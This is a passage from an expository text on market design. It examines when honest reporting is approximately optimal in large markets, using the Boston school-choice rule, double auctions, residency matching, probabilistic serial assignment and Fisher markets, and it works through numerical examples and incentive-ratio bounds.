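Azevedo and Budish apply the theorem to a simplified Boston rule with a single round. Each student names one school. If more students name a school than it has room for, a lottery decides who gets in, and the other applicants get no place.

Suppose schools A and B each have room for one sixth of the students, as before, and the students form three equally large groups. *Flexible* students value a place at A at 1 and one at B at 0.8. *A fans* value A at 1 and B at 0.1, and *B fans* value B at 1 and A at 0.1.

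In equilibrium, A fans point to A and B fans point to B, while the flexible students must split between the two schools. If they all pointed to A, the chance of a place would be 1/4 at A and 1/2 at B, so any one of them would gain by switching to B, raising her expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.4. If they all pointed to B, the chances would be reversed and any one of them would gain by switching to A.

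Write *x* for the share of all students who are flexible and point to A. Then 1/3 + *x* of the students point to A and 2/3 − *x* point to B. Flexible students are indifferent when the chance at A is 0.8 times the chance at B, which means that

2/3 − *x* = 0.8 · (1/3 + *x*), so *x* = 2/9.

Two thirds of the flexible students therefore point to A and one third to B. In all, 5/9 of the students point to A and 4/9 to B, so the chance of a place is (1/6) ÷ (5/9) = 0.30 at A and (1/6) ÷ (4/9) = 0.375 at B. A flexible student's expected payoff is 0.30 from pointing to either school.

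Real families would find this hard to arrange, because the flexible students have to split two to one and none of them knows which way to go. With a proxy, they don't need to know. If 6,000 students report honestly, the office counts 2,000 of each type, solves the same equation and points about 3,333 students to A and 2,667 to B. The chances are again 0.30 and 0.375.

Nobody gains by lying to the proxy. A flexible student who poses as an A fan or a B fan still gets 0.30. An A fan who poses as a B fan gets 0.375 × 0.1, or about 0.04, instead of 0.30.

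The proxy does better than an ordinary revelation mechanism when the forecast is wrong. If hardly any students report being flexible, two thirds report being A fans and one third B fans, the chances are about 1/4 at A and 1/2 at B. An office that relied on the old forecast would still point a flexible student to A two thirds of the time. She would get 0.30 on average, but could get 0.40 by posing as a B fan. The proxy uses the actual reports, so it points her to B, her better choice, and she gets 0.40 by reporting honestly.

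Some economists have defended the Boston rule because its equilibria reflect how strongly students prefer a school. Deferred acceptance, the usual alternative, uses only rankings, so it treats flexible students and A fans alike. If the schools have no priorities and one lottery breaks all ties, a student in either group has the same chances as under random priority, 1/4 at A and 1/12 at B.

| Rule | Flexible student | A fan | B fan | Average |
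|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, honest rankings | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.303 |
| One-round Boston rule in equilibrium, or its proxy with honest reports | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.325 |

Under the Boston rule, students who ask for A give up their chance at B, so some flexible students leave A to those who want it most. Average utility is about 7% higher, but the flexible students lose about 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one thinks students' utilities can be added together.

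The proxy rule closely resembles the Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudo-market, and in this example the two give identical results. If each student had a budget of 1, a guaranteed place would be priced at 3.33 at A and 2.67 at B, so a whole budget would buy a 0.30 chance of A or a 0.375 chance of B. The two rules differ when a school has spare places. In the pseudo-market, a student can spend her budget on a chance at a popular school and, if she fails to get in, take a free place at the undersubscribed one, whereas in the one-round Boston rule she would get no place.

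Azevedo and Budish call this result stylised because real Boston rules have several rounds. Later rounds would not matter in this example, since both schools fill up in the first round, but neither version of the paper extends the general result to several rounds.

### When small changes in beliefs matter

The theorem needs the continuity condition because the count rarely matches the true distribution exactly. If 6,000 students report honestly, the number who prefer A might be 1,960 or 2,040. If the equilibrium changed abruptly between those counts, the proxy could play the wrong equilibrium.

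In the Boston example, the chances stay at 0.30 at A and 0.375 at B as long as A fans make up at most 5/9 of the reports and B fans at most 4/9, because the flexible students adjust which school they point to. Beyond that range, the chances change gradually. If A fans are 60% of the reports, for instance, all the flexible students point to B, and the chances are 0.278 at A and 0.417 at B.

Azevedo and Budish prove more generally that the one-round rule has only one possible set of admission chances for each distribution. If two equilibria had different chances, some schools would be easier to enter in the first than in the second. But those schools would attract at least as many students in the first, so they could not be easier to enter. The chances also vary continuously with the distribution. Which students point to which school is not always unique, since two indifferent types can swap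 schools without affecting anyone's chances.

Auction outcomes are more sensitive to bidders' beliefs. A slight change in those beliefs may lead bidders in a uniform-price auction to shade their bids a little more. If demand at $6 had barely covered supply, it would then fall short, and the price would drop to $5 for every winner.

For such cases, Azevedo and Budish use a weaker condition, *quasi-continuity*, which allows outcomes to jump if regions without jumps surround every jump. The proxy still reproduces the outcomes at distributions where they do not jump, and where they do, some SP-L rule gives a mixture of the outcomes intended for distributions very close by. In the auction, the price would sometimes be $6 and sometimes $5, depending on which side of the jump the count fell.

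They also report counterexamples that fail quasi-continuity, in which the proxy does not achieve even this weaker approximation, but they describe these examples as far from any market design application. They add that another SP-L rule might still succeed when the proxy fails, so the proxy's failure does not prove that Bayes-Nash rules can do more.

A contrived rule for the dinner club illustrates the point. Each member prefers chicken with probability *p* and fish otherwise, and all members know *p*. The club wants to serve everyone chicken if *p* is exactly 1/2 and fish if not. In equilibrium, the members can announce whether *p* is 1/2, and the club follows the majority. Since everybody gives the same answer, no single member can change the result by lying.

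A proxy that counts preferences fails when *p* is 1/2, because the count almost never splits exactly evenly. With 10,000 members, it does so less than 1% of the time. A rule that serves chicken whenever the share of chicken lovers is within *n*^(−1/4) of 1/2 would work. For 10,000 members, that means between 40% and 60%. If *p* is 1/2, the share almost certainly falls inside that range. If *p* is anything else, the range becomes too narrow to include the share as the club grows. The rule is SP-L because everyone gets the same dish.

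Some rules, though, cannot be approximated by any rule that uses only the members' preferences. Suppose the club serves chicken when *p* is a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers) and fish otherwise. The same equilibrium works, because the members know *p* and can announce whether it is rational. But if a rule uses only preferences, the probability that it serves chicken at each market size is a polynomial in *p*, so it changes smoothly. A sequence of smooth functions cannot converge at every *p* to a function that jumps at every point.

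The advantage of Bayes-Nash here comes from assuming that participants know the distribution exactly, when a finite count can reveal it only roughly. No designer would want to rely on that assumption. It is still unknown exactly which rules leave a gap and whether any of them is useful. Azevedo and Budish therefore conclude only that a researcher may be justified in looking among SP-L rules. A Bayes-Nash rule that did much better would have to be extremely sensitive to beliefs, and participants would have to share those beliefs and know how to act on them.

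A continuous rule also does not always have continuous equilibrium outcomes. Mas-Colell and Vives (1993), in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, give the example of trading games devised by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which have continuous rules but can have several equilibria. A proxy has to pick one equilibrium for each distribution, and there may be no way to do so without jumping from one kind to another at some point. Theorem 2 puts its condition on the equilibrium outcomes, so a designer cannot just check the rule. In the 2016 version, Azevedo and Budish say that a condition on the rule itself would be better.

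Mas-Colell and Vives had answered a related question, assuming that the designer knows the distribution, as in the revelation principle. The designer looks for a continuous rule with essentially one equilibrium outcome in a continuum economy. If a rule yields only a competitive allocation there, then with probability close to one every Bayesian equilibrium of a large finite economy is almost efficient. Unlike Theorem 2, this result covers every equilibrium, but it relies on the designer knowing the distribution.

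### Costs that the theorem leaves out

Azevedo and Budish describe SP-L as "approximately costless" relative to Bayes-Nash, and say that manipulable rules are a preventable mistake in large markets. The theorem supports this only for outcomes and does not cover the effort of running or explaining a proxy.

Families may find a proxy opaque. Under the one-round Boston rule, they can see that they pointed to A and lost a lottery. Under the proxy, a flexible student may learn that the office pointed her to B based on an equilibrium she cannot check. She has to trust both the calculation and the claim that her honest report helped her. The office must also be able to find an equilibrium for any count it receives, which is easy with two schools but may be hard with a hundred.

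The proxy also needs more information than a ranking. Flexible students and A fans rank the schools identically, so the office has to know how much less they like B. If an A fan carelessly reported B's value as 0.9 instead of 0.1, the office would point her to B, and her expected value would fall from 0.30 to about 0.04. Under deferred acceptance, she would only have had to report which school she liked better.

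Azevedo and Budish think that designers can overcome both problems with clear explanations and a well-tested way of collecting preferences, citing the work on course allocation at Wharton. That seems reasonable for business students who choose courses every term. A family that applies to a school once has less reason to learn how to put numbers on its preferences and less chance to correct a mistake.

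The theorem also assumes that people know the distribution of types in the equilibrium it reproduces. Families unsure which school would be popular might have pointed to a different school. The proxy acts on a count they could not see, so it does not reproduce what they would have done. Its choices may well be better than theirs, but the theorem does not show whether they are.

Finally, the equilibrium may benefit students too little to justify using the Boston rule. Azevedo and Budish note that researchers still disagree about how much better off students are in the Boston rule's equilibria than under deferred acceptance, and expect the simpler rule to be the better choice if the difference is small. The 7% gain in the example above comes from a case with equal numbers of flexible students and A fans, who feel very differently about B. If their feelings differed less, the gain would be smaller,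 and a few families who misjudged their own utilities could cancel it out.

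## How many participants are enough?

Azevedo and Budish prove results for large markets but don't specify how many participants make a market large. SP-L requires only that, for each distribution of reports and each ε > 0, there is some market size beyond which no lie gains more than ε. For example, a rule that runs a pay-as-bid auction when there are fewer than a billion bidders and a uniform-price auction otherwise is SP-L, although bidders would gain by shading their bids in any auction of realistic size.

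The number of participants needed depends on the rule, the gain from misreporting that a designer will tolerate, and the preferences people might have. It ranges from six traders on each side of a market to more students than could ever exist.

### Six buyers and six sellers

Double auctions are the most favourable case. Kojima and Pathak's *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2009) credits Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite, Steven Williams and others with showing that equilibrium bids in these auctions approach honest ones as the number of traders grows.

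Suppose *m* buyers each want one ticket and *m* sellers each own one. Each person's value for a ticket is drawn independently and uniformly between $0 and $1, and the auctioneer charges the highest price that clears the market. Sellers have no reason to misreport their values, because a seller who trades never sets the price. A buyer who trades sometimes does set it, so she bids less than her value.

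Say she values a ticket at *v* and bids *b*. If exactly *m* of the other 2*m* − 1 reports lie below *b*, her own bid is the price, and each cent she takes off it saves her a cent. But she loses the ticket, and with it a gain of *v* − *b*, if one of those *m* reports lies within that cent. The reports below *b* are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *b*, so the chance of losing the ticket is *m*/*b* for each dollar of the cut. She stops cutting when *m*(*v* − *b*)/*b* = 1, which gives

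*b* = *v* · *m*/(*m* + 1).

This is her best bid whether the other buyers bid honestly or shade in the same proportion. If they all shade this way, some worthwhile trades don't happen.

| Buyers and sellers on each side | Bid as a share of value | Share of the possible gains from trade that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.26% |

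Six traders on each side are enough to bring the loss from shading below 1%. With *m* traders on each side, the loss falls roughly as 1/(4*m*²). It falls faster than the shading does because shading only stops trades between people with nearly equal values. As the market grows, a smaller share of trades is lost, and each lost trade is worth less.

The bids are still far from honest. With six traders on each side, a buyer who values a ticket at 50 cents and faces eleven honest traders gains 2.4 cents on average by bidding honestly and 3.2 cents by bidding 43 cents. So six traders per side is enough for a designer who wants efficient trade, but not for one who wants to learn what people would really pay. The number needed also depends on the spread of values. In the $100 auction, where all the rival bids are the same, no number of bidders was enough.

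Kojima and Manea showed that honesty becomes exactly optimal at a finite market size under the probabilistic serial rule, but that size differs from agent to agent. In the copied three-agent economy, agent 1's lie stopped helping her at 1/(4(1 − *v*)) copies, where *v* was her value for her second choice. If *v* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among agents of her type, 1% of them can still gain from this lie with 25 copies, and 0.1% with 250. Adding copies keeps reducing that share, but it never reaches zero if agents can value two items almost equally.

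### More possible reports than people

Azevedo and Budish's theorem covers many more rules than these two, but the number of participants it requires grows with the number of types. Suppose there are *T* equally likely types and *n* participants, and utility runs from 0 to 1. The limit on one participant's influence then implies that lying under an envy-free rule gains a participant at most about √(*T*/(2*n*)). Lowering this bound to 0.05 requires 200 participants per type.

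| What each participant reports | Possible reports | Participants needed for a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One of two dates | 2 | 400 |
| A ranking of 3 items | 6 | 1,200 |
| A ranking of 5 schools | 120 | 24,000 |
| One of four grades for each of 10 courses | 1,048,576 | 210 million |
| A ranking of 10 schools | 3,628,800 | 726 million |
| A ranking of every timetable of 5 courses out of 10 | about 2 × 10⁴⁹⁷ | about 4 × 10⁴⁹⁹ |

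The last row is course allocation. Ten courses allow 252 timetables of five, and a student's type is a ranking of all of them, so there are 252! possible types. The number of timetables grows exponentially with the number of courses, and the number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of timetables. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore concede in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that the convergence guarantee gives a school of realistic size very little information.

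Schools usually ask students for something simpler, such as a grade for each course, and use a formula to turn the answers into utilities. This greatly reduces the number of types, but Budish and colleagues note that there are still far more types than students. Even with four grades and ten courses, the guarantee requires 210 million students.

The limit does not show that students can gain a lot in a school of 1,600, because it has to hold for every envy-free rule, including very strange ones. Suppose the dinner club asks its members to rank 252 menus and serves chicken if anyone submits one particular ranking, and fish otherwise. Everyone eats the same dish, so the rule is envy-free and SP-L. A member who wants chicken can still get it by submitting that ranking, which almost certainly nobody else will do in any club that could exist.

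No school would react so strongly to a single unusual report, but each rule needs its own proof of this, and a proof for A-CEEI looks infeasible. Finding its prices is computationally hard in the worst case, so schools use search procedures that raise the prices of oversubscribed courses and lower the others until demand roughly matches capacity. Budish and colleagues think nobody could work out theoretically how a false report would change the path of such a search.

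### Where a rejected doctor goes

In matching markets, the number of possible types grows with the market, because every new hospital gives doctors one more option to rank. According to Kojima and Pathak, the American residency match has more than 20,000 applicants a year and between 3,000 and 4,000 programmes, and each applicant ranks about 15. With 3,500 programmes, there are about 10⁵³ possible ranked lists of 15. Che and Tercieux (2017) study a market of this kind in *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* and note that Azevedo and Budish's result doesn't apply to it.

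Researchers trace the chain of rejections that starts when a hospital with one post falsely rejects a doctor under deferred acceptance. The chain ends when an applicant finds a vacant post or reaches the end of their list. The hospital gains only if a doctor it prefers to the one it rejected applies before the chain ends.

A rough calculation shows what matters. Suppose all hospitals are equally popular, *V* of them have a vacant post, and a new applicant has a chance *q* of being better than the hospital's previous ones. Whenever the chain reaches either a vacancy or our hospital, a vacancy is *V* times as likely. If the hospital keeps turning applicants away until a better one arrives, its chance of success is at most about

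*q*/(*q* + *V*).

The number of vacancies therefore matters more than the number of hospitals. Suppose 3,500 hospitals have one post each, and 3,500 doctors each list 15 hospitals at random. If we treat rejections as independent, about 58 posts stay vacant and the average hospital gets about four applications. A new applicant then beats the earlier ones about one time in five, and the lie succeeds about 0.3% of the time.

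Kojima and Pathak prove more generally that as the number of colleges grows, the expected share that could gain by lying while the others are honest goes to zero, even if each college knows everyone's preferences. In their model, every college finds all students acceptable, and no college has more than a fixed number of places. Each student draws a random preference list of a fixed length, on which popular colleges are more likely to appear. Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian had proved in 2005 that when each college has a single place, nearly every college gets the same student in all stable matchings, so few colleges can gain by misreporting.

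Colleges with several places can also lie about how many they have. Kojima and Pathak give an example of a college with three places and five applicants. By claiming to have only one place, it turns away three students it would have admitted and gets one it may value more than all three together. Kojima and Pathak also show that a college never needs a more complex lie than dropping some acceptable students from its list, which cuts the number of possible lies to check in the example from 975 to 32.

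The proof depends on short lists because they leave posts vacant, but a list of 15 is not obviously short. The proof can rely only on vacancies at hospitals with fewer interested doctors than posts. With one post per hospital and lists of length *k*, a hospital appears on nobody's list with probability of about *e*^(−*k*). Lists of five would leave about 24 of the 3,500 hospitals unlisted. With lists of 15, there is only about one chance in a thousand that even one hospital is unlisted, and it would take about 190 million hospitals for 58 to be unlisted on average.

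Kojima and Pathak's theorem allows the lists to grow with the market, but only more slowly than the logarithm of the number of colleges, and the logarithm of 3,500 is about eight. Given the 0.3%, the match may well be hard to manipulate, but the theorem does not prove this for a market of that size.

If doctors instead rank every hospital, and there are exactly as many posts as doctors, everyone is matched, so no vacancy can end the chain. The formula then gives a probability of one, because a hospital can keep rejecting doctors until it gets a better one. Kojima and Pathak say their conclusions fail when students find every college acceptable, citing a 1990 result by Donald Knuth, Rajeev Motwani and Boris Pittel.

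However, even a small imbalance changes this case. If the market has 3,500 doctors and one spare post, the average hospital receives about eight applications, a new applicant beats the earlier ones about one time in nine, and the chance of success falls to about 10%. With ten spare posts, it is about 1%. A hospital that couldn't foresee where the chain would lead would usually lose its doctor and end up with an empty post.

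### A few very popular hospitals

The theorem concerns the *share* of colleges that could gain by misreporting, so a few colleges may still be able to gain at every market size. Kojima and Pathak construct a market in which colleges 1 and 2 each have a one-third chance of being picked whenever a student draws a college, and all the others share the remaining third. College 1 prefers student 2 to student 1, and college 2 prefers student 1 to student 2.

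College 1 prefers student 2, and college 2 prefers student 1. With probability 1/36, student 1 ranks college 1 first and college 2 second, and student 2 ranks them the other way round. If college 1 then rejects student 1, he applies to college 2, which drops student 2 for him, and she applies to college 1. The probability stays at 1/36 as the number of colleges grows beyond three, because students draw each of the extra colleges more and more rarely. In the formula above, popularity multiplies *q*, and the popularity of the two colleges relative to the others grows as fast as the number of vacancies.

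Every college reporting honestly is an approximate equilibrium if the market is also *sufficiently thick*, meaning that the number of reasonably popular colleges with fewer interested students than places grows without limit as the market grows. Immorlica and Mahdian had claimed this result without the thickness condition, but the two-college example shows that it is needed. Kojima and Pathak acknowledge that thickness describes a sequence of growing markets, so nobody can check it in a single one. A city with 500 schools can count how many are popular and undersubscribed this year, but it can't observe how many there would be if it had 5,000.

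Che and Tercieux use a similar argument for a new version of deferred acceptance designed to prevent excessive competition for the same places. People apply one at a time, and once somebody has made a set number of applications, all tentative assignments become final and a new stage begins. A person can gain by lying only if they are about to end a stage and might prefer to apply for something safer. The chance of being that person is about one divided by the number of people assigned in the stage. Honesty is therefore approximately an equilibrium, even with no limit on the number of types.

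### Efficiency without a list of types

A designer may care less about whether people report honestly than about how much welfare is lost when they don't. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, bound this loss without assuming a finite list of types. They think such an assumption is often undesirable because it implies far fewer possible valuations and bidding strategies than bidders. They use the *price of anarchy*, which compares total welfare at a benchmark outcome with welfare at the worst equilibrium of strategic play. A ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium loses no welfare relative to the benchmark.

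In a Fisher market with *g* goods, welfare under honest reports is at most *e*^(*g*/*L*) times welfare under strategic play, where *L* is the total of all budgets divided by the largest one. If all buyers have the same budget, *L* is the number of buyers. With ten goods and 1,000 such buyers, strategic play reduces welfare by at most about 1%, however varied the buyers' tastes are.

The limit requires that a higher price for one good never lowers demand for another. This excludes people who want goods in fixed proportions, such as a left shoe with every right shoe. Cole and Tao note that in some markets of that kind, the ratio is at least the number of goods even with many buyers.

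Cole and Tao's result for auctions also has to deal with what they call the *bullying* equilibrium. Suppose the winner of a single item pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values it at $1 bids $200, and a bidder who values it at $100 bids zero. Neither gains by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Copying every bidder and item *n* times preserves this equilibrium, because there are still exactly as many items as bullies. If the number of items is uncertain, the bullies will sometimes outnumber them, and a winning bully will then pay $200 for an item worth $1 to them. Cole and Tao therefore assume that supply is random, and prove that the worst equilibrium approaches full efficiency as the auction grows.

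The theorem gives explicit constants, so we can calculate how many bidders it requires. Suppose each bidder wants one unit and values it between $0 and $1, with all amounts equally likely, and the auctioneer tosses a coin for each bidder to decide whether to add a unit to the supply. With fewer than about 53,000 bidders, the formula does not rule out even the largest possible loss. Guaranteeing that the loss is at most 1% takes nearly three billion bidders.

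Twelve traders were enough in the double auction above, but that calculation covered only one well-behaved equilibrium under one distribution of values. Cole and Tao's limit has to hold for many distributions and for every equilibrium, including those with extreme overbidding. Each extension of the guarantee requires more bidders, and it remains unclear how many a real auction needs.

### Honesty for everyone at once

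Nguyen and colleagues give explicit market sizes for *uniform strategy-proofness*, which means that, with high probability, nobody in a large market has a reason to misreport. Their mechanism rounds the count of each type up to a point on a randomly placed grid, then calculates prices from the rounded counts.

With *n* participants and *T* types, they space the grid points *T*√*n* apart. One person's report can change a rounded count only if the true count is within one of a grid point, which happens in three grid placements out of every *T*√*n*. Adding up this chance over all *T* types gives

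3*T*/(*T*√*n*) = 3/√*n*.

The bound does not depend on the number of types. With 3,600 participants there is at most a 5% chance that anybody can affect the prices, and with 90,000 at most a 1% chance. Unlike the guarantee for SP-L rules, this guarantee seems to hold for ordinary numbers of people no matter how varied their preferences are.

Efficiency is harder to guarantee when there are more types. With six types and 3,600 students, the grid points are 360 apart, while the average type has 600 students. The office may therefore set prices for a school much larger than the real one and leave many seats empty. To guarantee with 95% probability that the outcome is efficient for seat numbers within 5% of the real ones, the proof needs 64*T*⁴/0.05² participants if all *T* types are equally common. That is 33 million for six types. If the types are all the possible rankings of 252 timetables,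 the number has almost 2,000 digits.

The proof also seems to leave a gap when some types are rare. Zero is always a grid point, so the office leaves the count at zero for a type that nobody reports. If one person reports that type, the office rounds the count from one up to the next grid point, which may be hundreds. A single report can thus add hundreds of imaginary students to the price calculation, wherever the grid lies. The person who made the report may not benefit, but the argument that nobody can affect prices no longer works. In a school with 1,600 students and 252! possible rankings, almost all rankings go unreported.

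When every type has many members, the gap does not matter and the guarantee is as strong as Nguyen and colleagues intended. Types are more likely to be this large if the office asks students for something coarse, such as which of six subjects they prefer, than if it asks them to rank timetables.

### Limits for a forecast market

Echenique and colleagues also give a limit for finite markets, for their mechanism that starts from a forecast of the mix of types. If the reports and supplies differ from the forecast by a distance *d*, a lie gains at most

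*C* · (*d* + 1/*N*)

with *N* participants, once *N* is large enough. The constant *C* is the same for every market size, but the paper does not calculate it.

*C* can be large because of two steps in the proof. One compares the best division of seats when students can receive fractions of a timetable with the best division when they cannot, and allows for a difference proportional to the number of timetables multiplied by the number of types. The other divides by the share of the rarest type. With 252 timetables and only six equally common types, these two steps alone put the limit at more than 50,000/*N* on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Even if the forecast were exactly right, the limit would fall to 0.05 only with more than a million students.

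When each person receives a single item, the first of these steps is unnecessary, because any set of individual lotteries that uses up the supply on average can be carried out exactly. Timetables are therefore difficult partly because they are indivisible combinations and partly because there are so many ways to rank them.

The forecast error usually matters more than the number of participants. Even if the students are independent draws from exactly the population that the office expected, the mix of types in a group of 10,000 will differ from the forecast by a distance of up to about 0.01, a hundred times as large as 1/*N*. The limit on the gain then shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of *N*. If the forecast is wrong, say because a new degree programme has changed what students want, the limit stays at about *C* times the error however many students there are.

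## What does analysing the actual market show?

Almost none of the guarantees for large markets cover a school with 500 students. Its administrators could instead ask how much one student could gain by misreporting at their own school. Some researchers prove a limit on this gain that holds in every market, whatever its size or composition. Others apply a rule to real reports, change one person's report at a time, and check whether that person does better.

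### The incentive ratio

Chen, Deng and Zhang, in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?*, introduced a measure called the *incentive ratio* in 2011. It is the largest factor by which a participant can multiply their utility by misreporting, over all true preferences and all reports by the others:

incentive ratio = max (utility from the best lie ÷ utility from the truth).

A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. In the three-agent example of the probabilistic serial rule, agent 1's lie raises her utility from 0.75 to 0.80, a factor of 1.07. If she valued *a* almost as much as *b*, the factor would be 1.11.

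The definition assumes that the manipulator knows every other report and can find the best possible lie. For the probabilistic serial rule, finding that lie is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on what real people could gain by lying.

The gains in the definition of SP-L are also differences on a scale from 0 to 1, not ratios. A ratio of 2 could be a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. If reporting truthfully yields nothing, as in a pay-as-bid auction, even a tiny gain from misreporting makes the ratio infinite.

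### Taking the manipulator out

Wang and colleagues proved that the probabilistic serial rule has an incentive ratio of 3/2 when there are at least as many agents as items. Because the rule uses only rankings, they could first reduce the problem to a manipulator who values her top few items equally and the rest at zero. Any utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted mixture of these simple ones, and a mixture's ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio among its parts.

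Suppose agent 1 wants certain items equally and nothing else. If she reports honestly, she eats wanted items continuously until the last one runs out at time *T*, so her utility is *T*. If she lies, the wanted items run out at some time *T′* and she eats at most *T′* of them, so her gain from lying is limited by how much later *T′* can be than *T*.

Wang and colleagues bound agent 1's ratio by removing her from the market. They show that when an agent stops eating, no item runs out sooner. So the wanted items last at least as long without agent 1 as they do with her, whatever she reports. Her ratio is therefore at most the time at which those items run out without her, divided by *T*.

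If *T* is below 1/2, at least three people must have been eating each of her items when it ran out, because two people cannot finish an item before time 1/2. Without her, two or more others eat what she would have eaten, which takes them at most half the time she spent on it, so the wanted items run out by 1.5*T*. If *T* is 2/3 or more, the same limit holds because there are no more items than agents. Nobody can eat more than one unit, so eating ends by time 1, which is at most 1.5*T*. If *T* is between 1/2 and 2/3, one of her items may have had only one other eater, and Wang and colleagues need a longer argument to reach the same limit.

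Their example that approaches 3/2 shows what kind of growth helps a manipulator. Suppose there are ten agents and ten items. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items in the order 1 to 10, and the other eight do the same except that they put item 1 last. Agent 1 wants only items 1 to 4. If she is honest, she shares item 1 with agent 2 until time 1/2, and by then items 2 to 4 are gone. But she can leave item 1 until later, because only agent 2 is eating it. If she starts on item 2 instead, she and the eight others finish items 2 to 4 by time 1/3. She then returns to item 1 and shares what is left of it until time 2/3.

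The result depends on whether new participants bring new kinds of item or more copies of the old ones.

| Market | Utility from the truth | Utility from the lie | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 10 items | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| 100 agents, 100 items | 0.500 | 0.742 | 1.48 |
| 10 copies of the first market | 0.500 | 0.519 | 1.04 |
| 100 copies of the first market | 0.500 | 0.502 | 1.004 |

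The factor rises towards 1.5 with more kinds of item. It falls towards 1 with more copies, as Kojima and Manea's result would suggest. Both changes make the market large, but agent 1 loses her influence over when item 1 runs out only when copies are added.

Typical gains are much smaller. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 random markets for each size from 8 to 20 agents, with one copy of each item and as many items as agents. The manipulator wanted between two and six items, and the researchers tried every order in which she could list them. Her best order raised her utility by 2% to 6% on average. The average gain rose with market size, because a larger market again meant more kinds of item.

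Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, removed the condition on the number of items and showed that the exact ratio with *n* agents is 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 1.5 for two agents, 1.75 for three and 1.998 for ten. Their two-agent example has three items. Agent 1 values the first at 1, the second at almost 1 and the third at nothing. Agent 2 values the second at 1, the third at almost 1 and the first at nothing. If both are honest, agent 1 gets all of the first item and half of the third, for a utility of 1. If she starts on the second item instead, she gets half of it before it runs out and then all of the first, because agent 2 doesn't want it. Her utility rises to almost 1.5.

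### Markets with budgets

In *Incentive ratio*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) found the incentive ratios of Fisher markets, in which people spend fixed budgets, for three standard kinds of preference.

| Preferences | What they mean | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes, including linear | A higher price for one item never lowers demand for another | 2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | A buyer spends fixed shares of her budget on the items, whatever the prices | about 1.445 |
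| Leontief | A buyer wants the items in fixed proportions | just under 2 |

In an example with linear utilities, a buyer can nearly double her utility by misreporting her preferences. Ann has $10 and Bob has $90. Ann values all of item 2 nine times as much as all of item 1, and Bob values it 99 times as much. If both are honest, item 1 costs $10 and item 2 costs $90, so Ann gets item 1 and Bob gets item 2. If Ann claims to share Bob's tastes, item 1 costs $1 and item 2 costs $99. Both buyers appear indifferent between the items at these prices, and if the office breaks the tie in Ann's favour, she gets item 1 for $1 and spends her other $9 on an eleventh of item 2. If item 1 is worth 1 to her, her utility rises from 1 to 1.82.

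The proof that nobody can more than double their utility by lying compares a liar's new purchases with her old ones, at the old prices. Her new purchases of items that have not become cheaper would have cost no more at the old prices than she pays now, which is at most her whole budget. They therefore give her no more utility than she had when honest, because she was already getting the most utility her budget could buy at those prices.

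The other buyers now spend at least as much in total on the items that have become cheaper, although total spending on those items has fallen. She must therefore be spending less on them, by at least the total fall in their prices. Since she cannot hold more than the whole supply, her new holdings of these items would have cost no more at the old prices than her old ones did. Her gain therefore cannot exceed her original utility.

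For Cobb-Douglas preferences, the limit follows from how much spending a buyer can move. If she honestly spends a share *α* of her budget on an item, moving her whole budget to it gets her at most 1/*α* times as much of it. Because the item has weight *α* in her utility, her utility grows by a factor of at most (1/*α*)^*α*. This factor peaks at about 1.445, when *α* is about 0.37. Moving money to several items does no better.

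Suppose a buyer with $1 honestly spends 37 cents on item 1 and 63 cents on item 2, while a rival with $100 spends all but a hundredth of a cent on item 1. She gets nearly all of item 2 for her 63 cents. If she claims to want to spend 99 cents on item 1 and one cent on item 2, she still gets 99% of item 2 and 2.7 times as much of item 1, which raises her utility by 43%. This works because she is almost the only buyer of item 2, even though she has only a hundredth of the money in the market.

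Leontief preferences allow a different trick. Suppose one buyer has $3.96 and wants 99 parts of item 1 to one part of item 2, while another has $96.04 and wants 49 parts to 51. With honest reports, item 1 is scarce and costs $100, item 2 is free, and the first buyer gets about 4% of item 1. But almost all of item 2 is used too, so if she claims to want about two parts of item 1 to one part of item 2, item 2 becomes scarce and item 1 becomes free. The other buyer can then afford only 96% of item 2 and needs only 92% of item 1. The first buyer takes the rest of item 1, nearly 8%, and almost doubles her utility.

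In their 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues proved that the ratio for Leontief markets does not depend on the number of buyers or items. In the example, splitting the $96.04 among a thousand identical buyers would change nothing for the manipulator. This does not contradict the theorem of Postlewaite and Roberts, because the ratio depends on the worst market of each size. Here, in the worst market with a thousand buyers, the manipulator has about 40 times as much money as anyone else, and both items are almost exactly balanced, much like in the $100 auction.

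*Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) linked the two approaches. It showed that when buyers treat items as substitutes, a buyer's possible gain from lying shrinks as their largest share of any item falls, and vanishes in a large market where nobody has a noticeable share. A group that lies together can multiply its utility by at most 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the group's largest share of any item, so a group with a 10% share can multiply its utility by at most 1.11. The Leontief example shows why the restriction to substitutes matters, since the manipulator there never held more than 8% of either item.

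With other preferences, the gain from misreporting has no limit. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a buyer with $1 values two items equally, and a rival with $99 wants almost all of item 2 before he wants any of item 1. If both report honestly, each item is priced at $50, and her dollar buys 2% of one. If she claims to value item 2 199 times as much as item 1, the price of item 2 rises to $99.50 and the price of item 1 falls to 50 cents. The rival spends all his money on item 2, and she buys the whole of item 1. Her utility is at least 50 times what it was, and this factor grows without limit as her budget shrinks.

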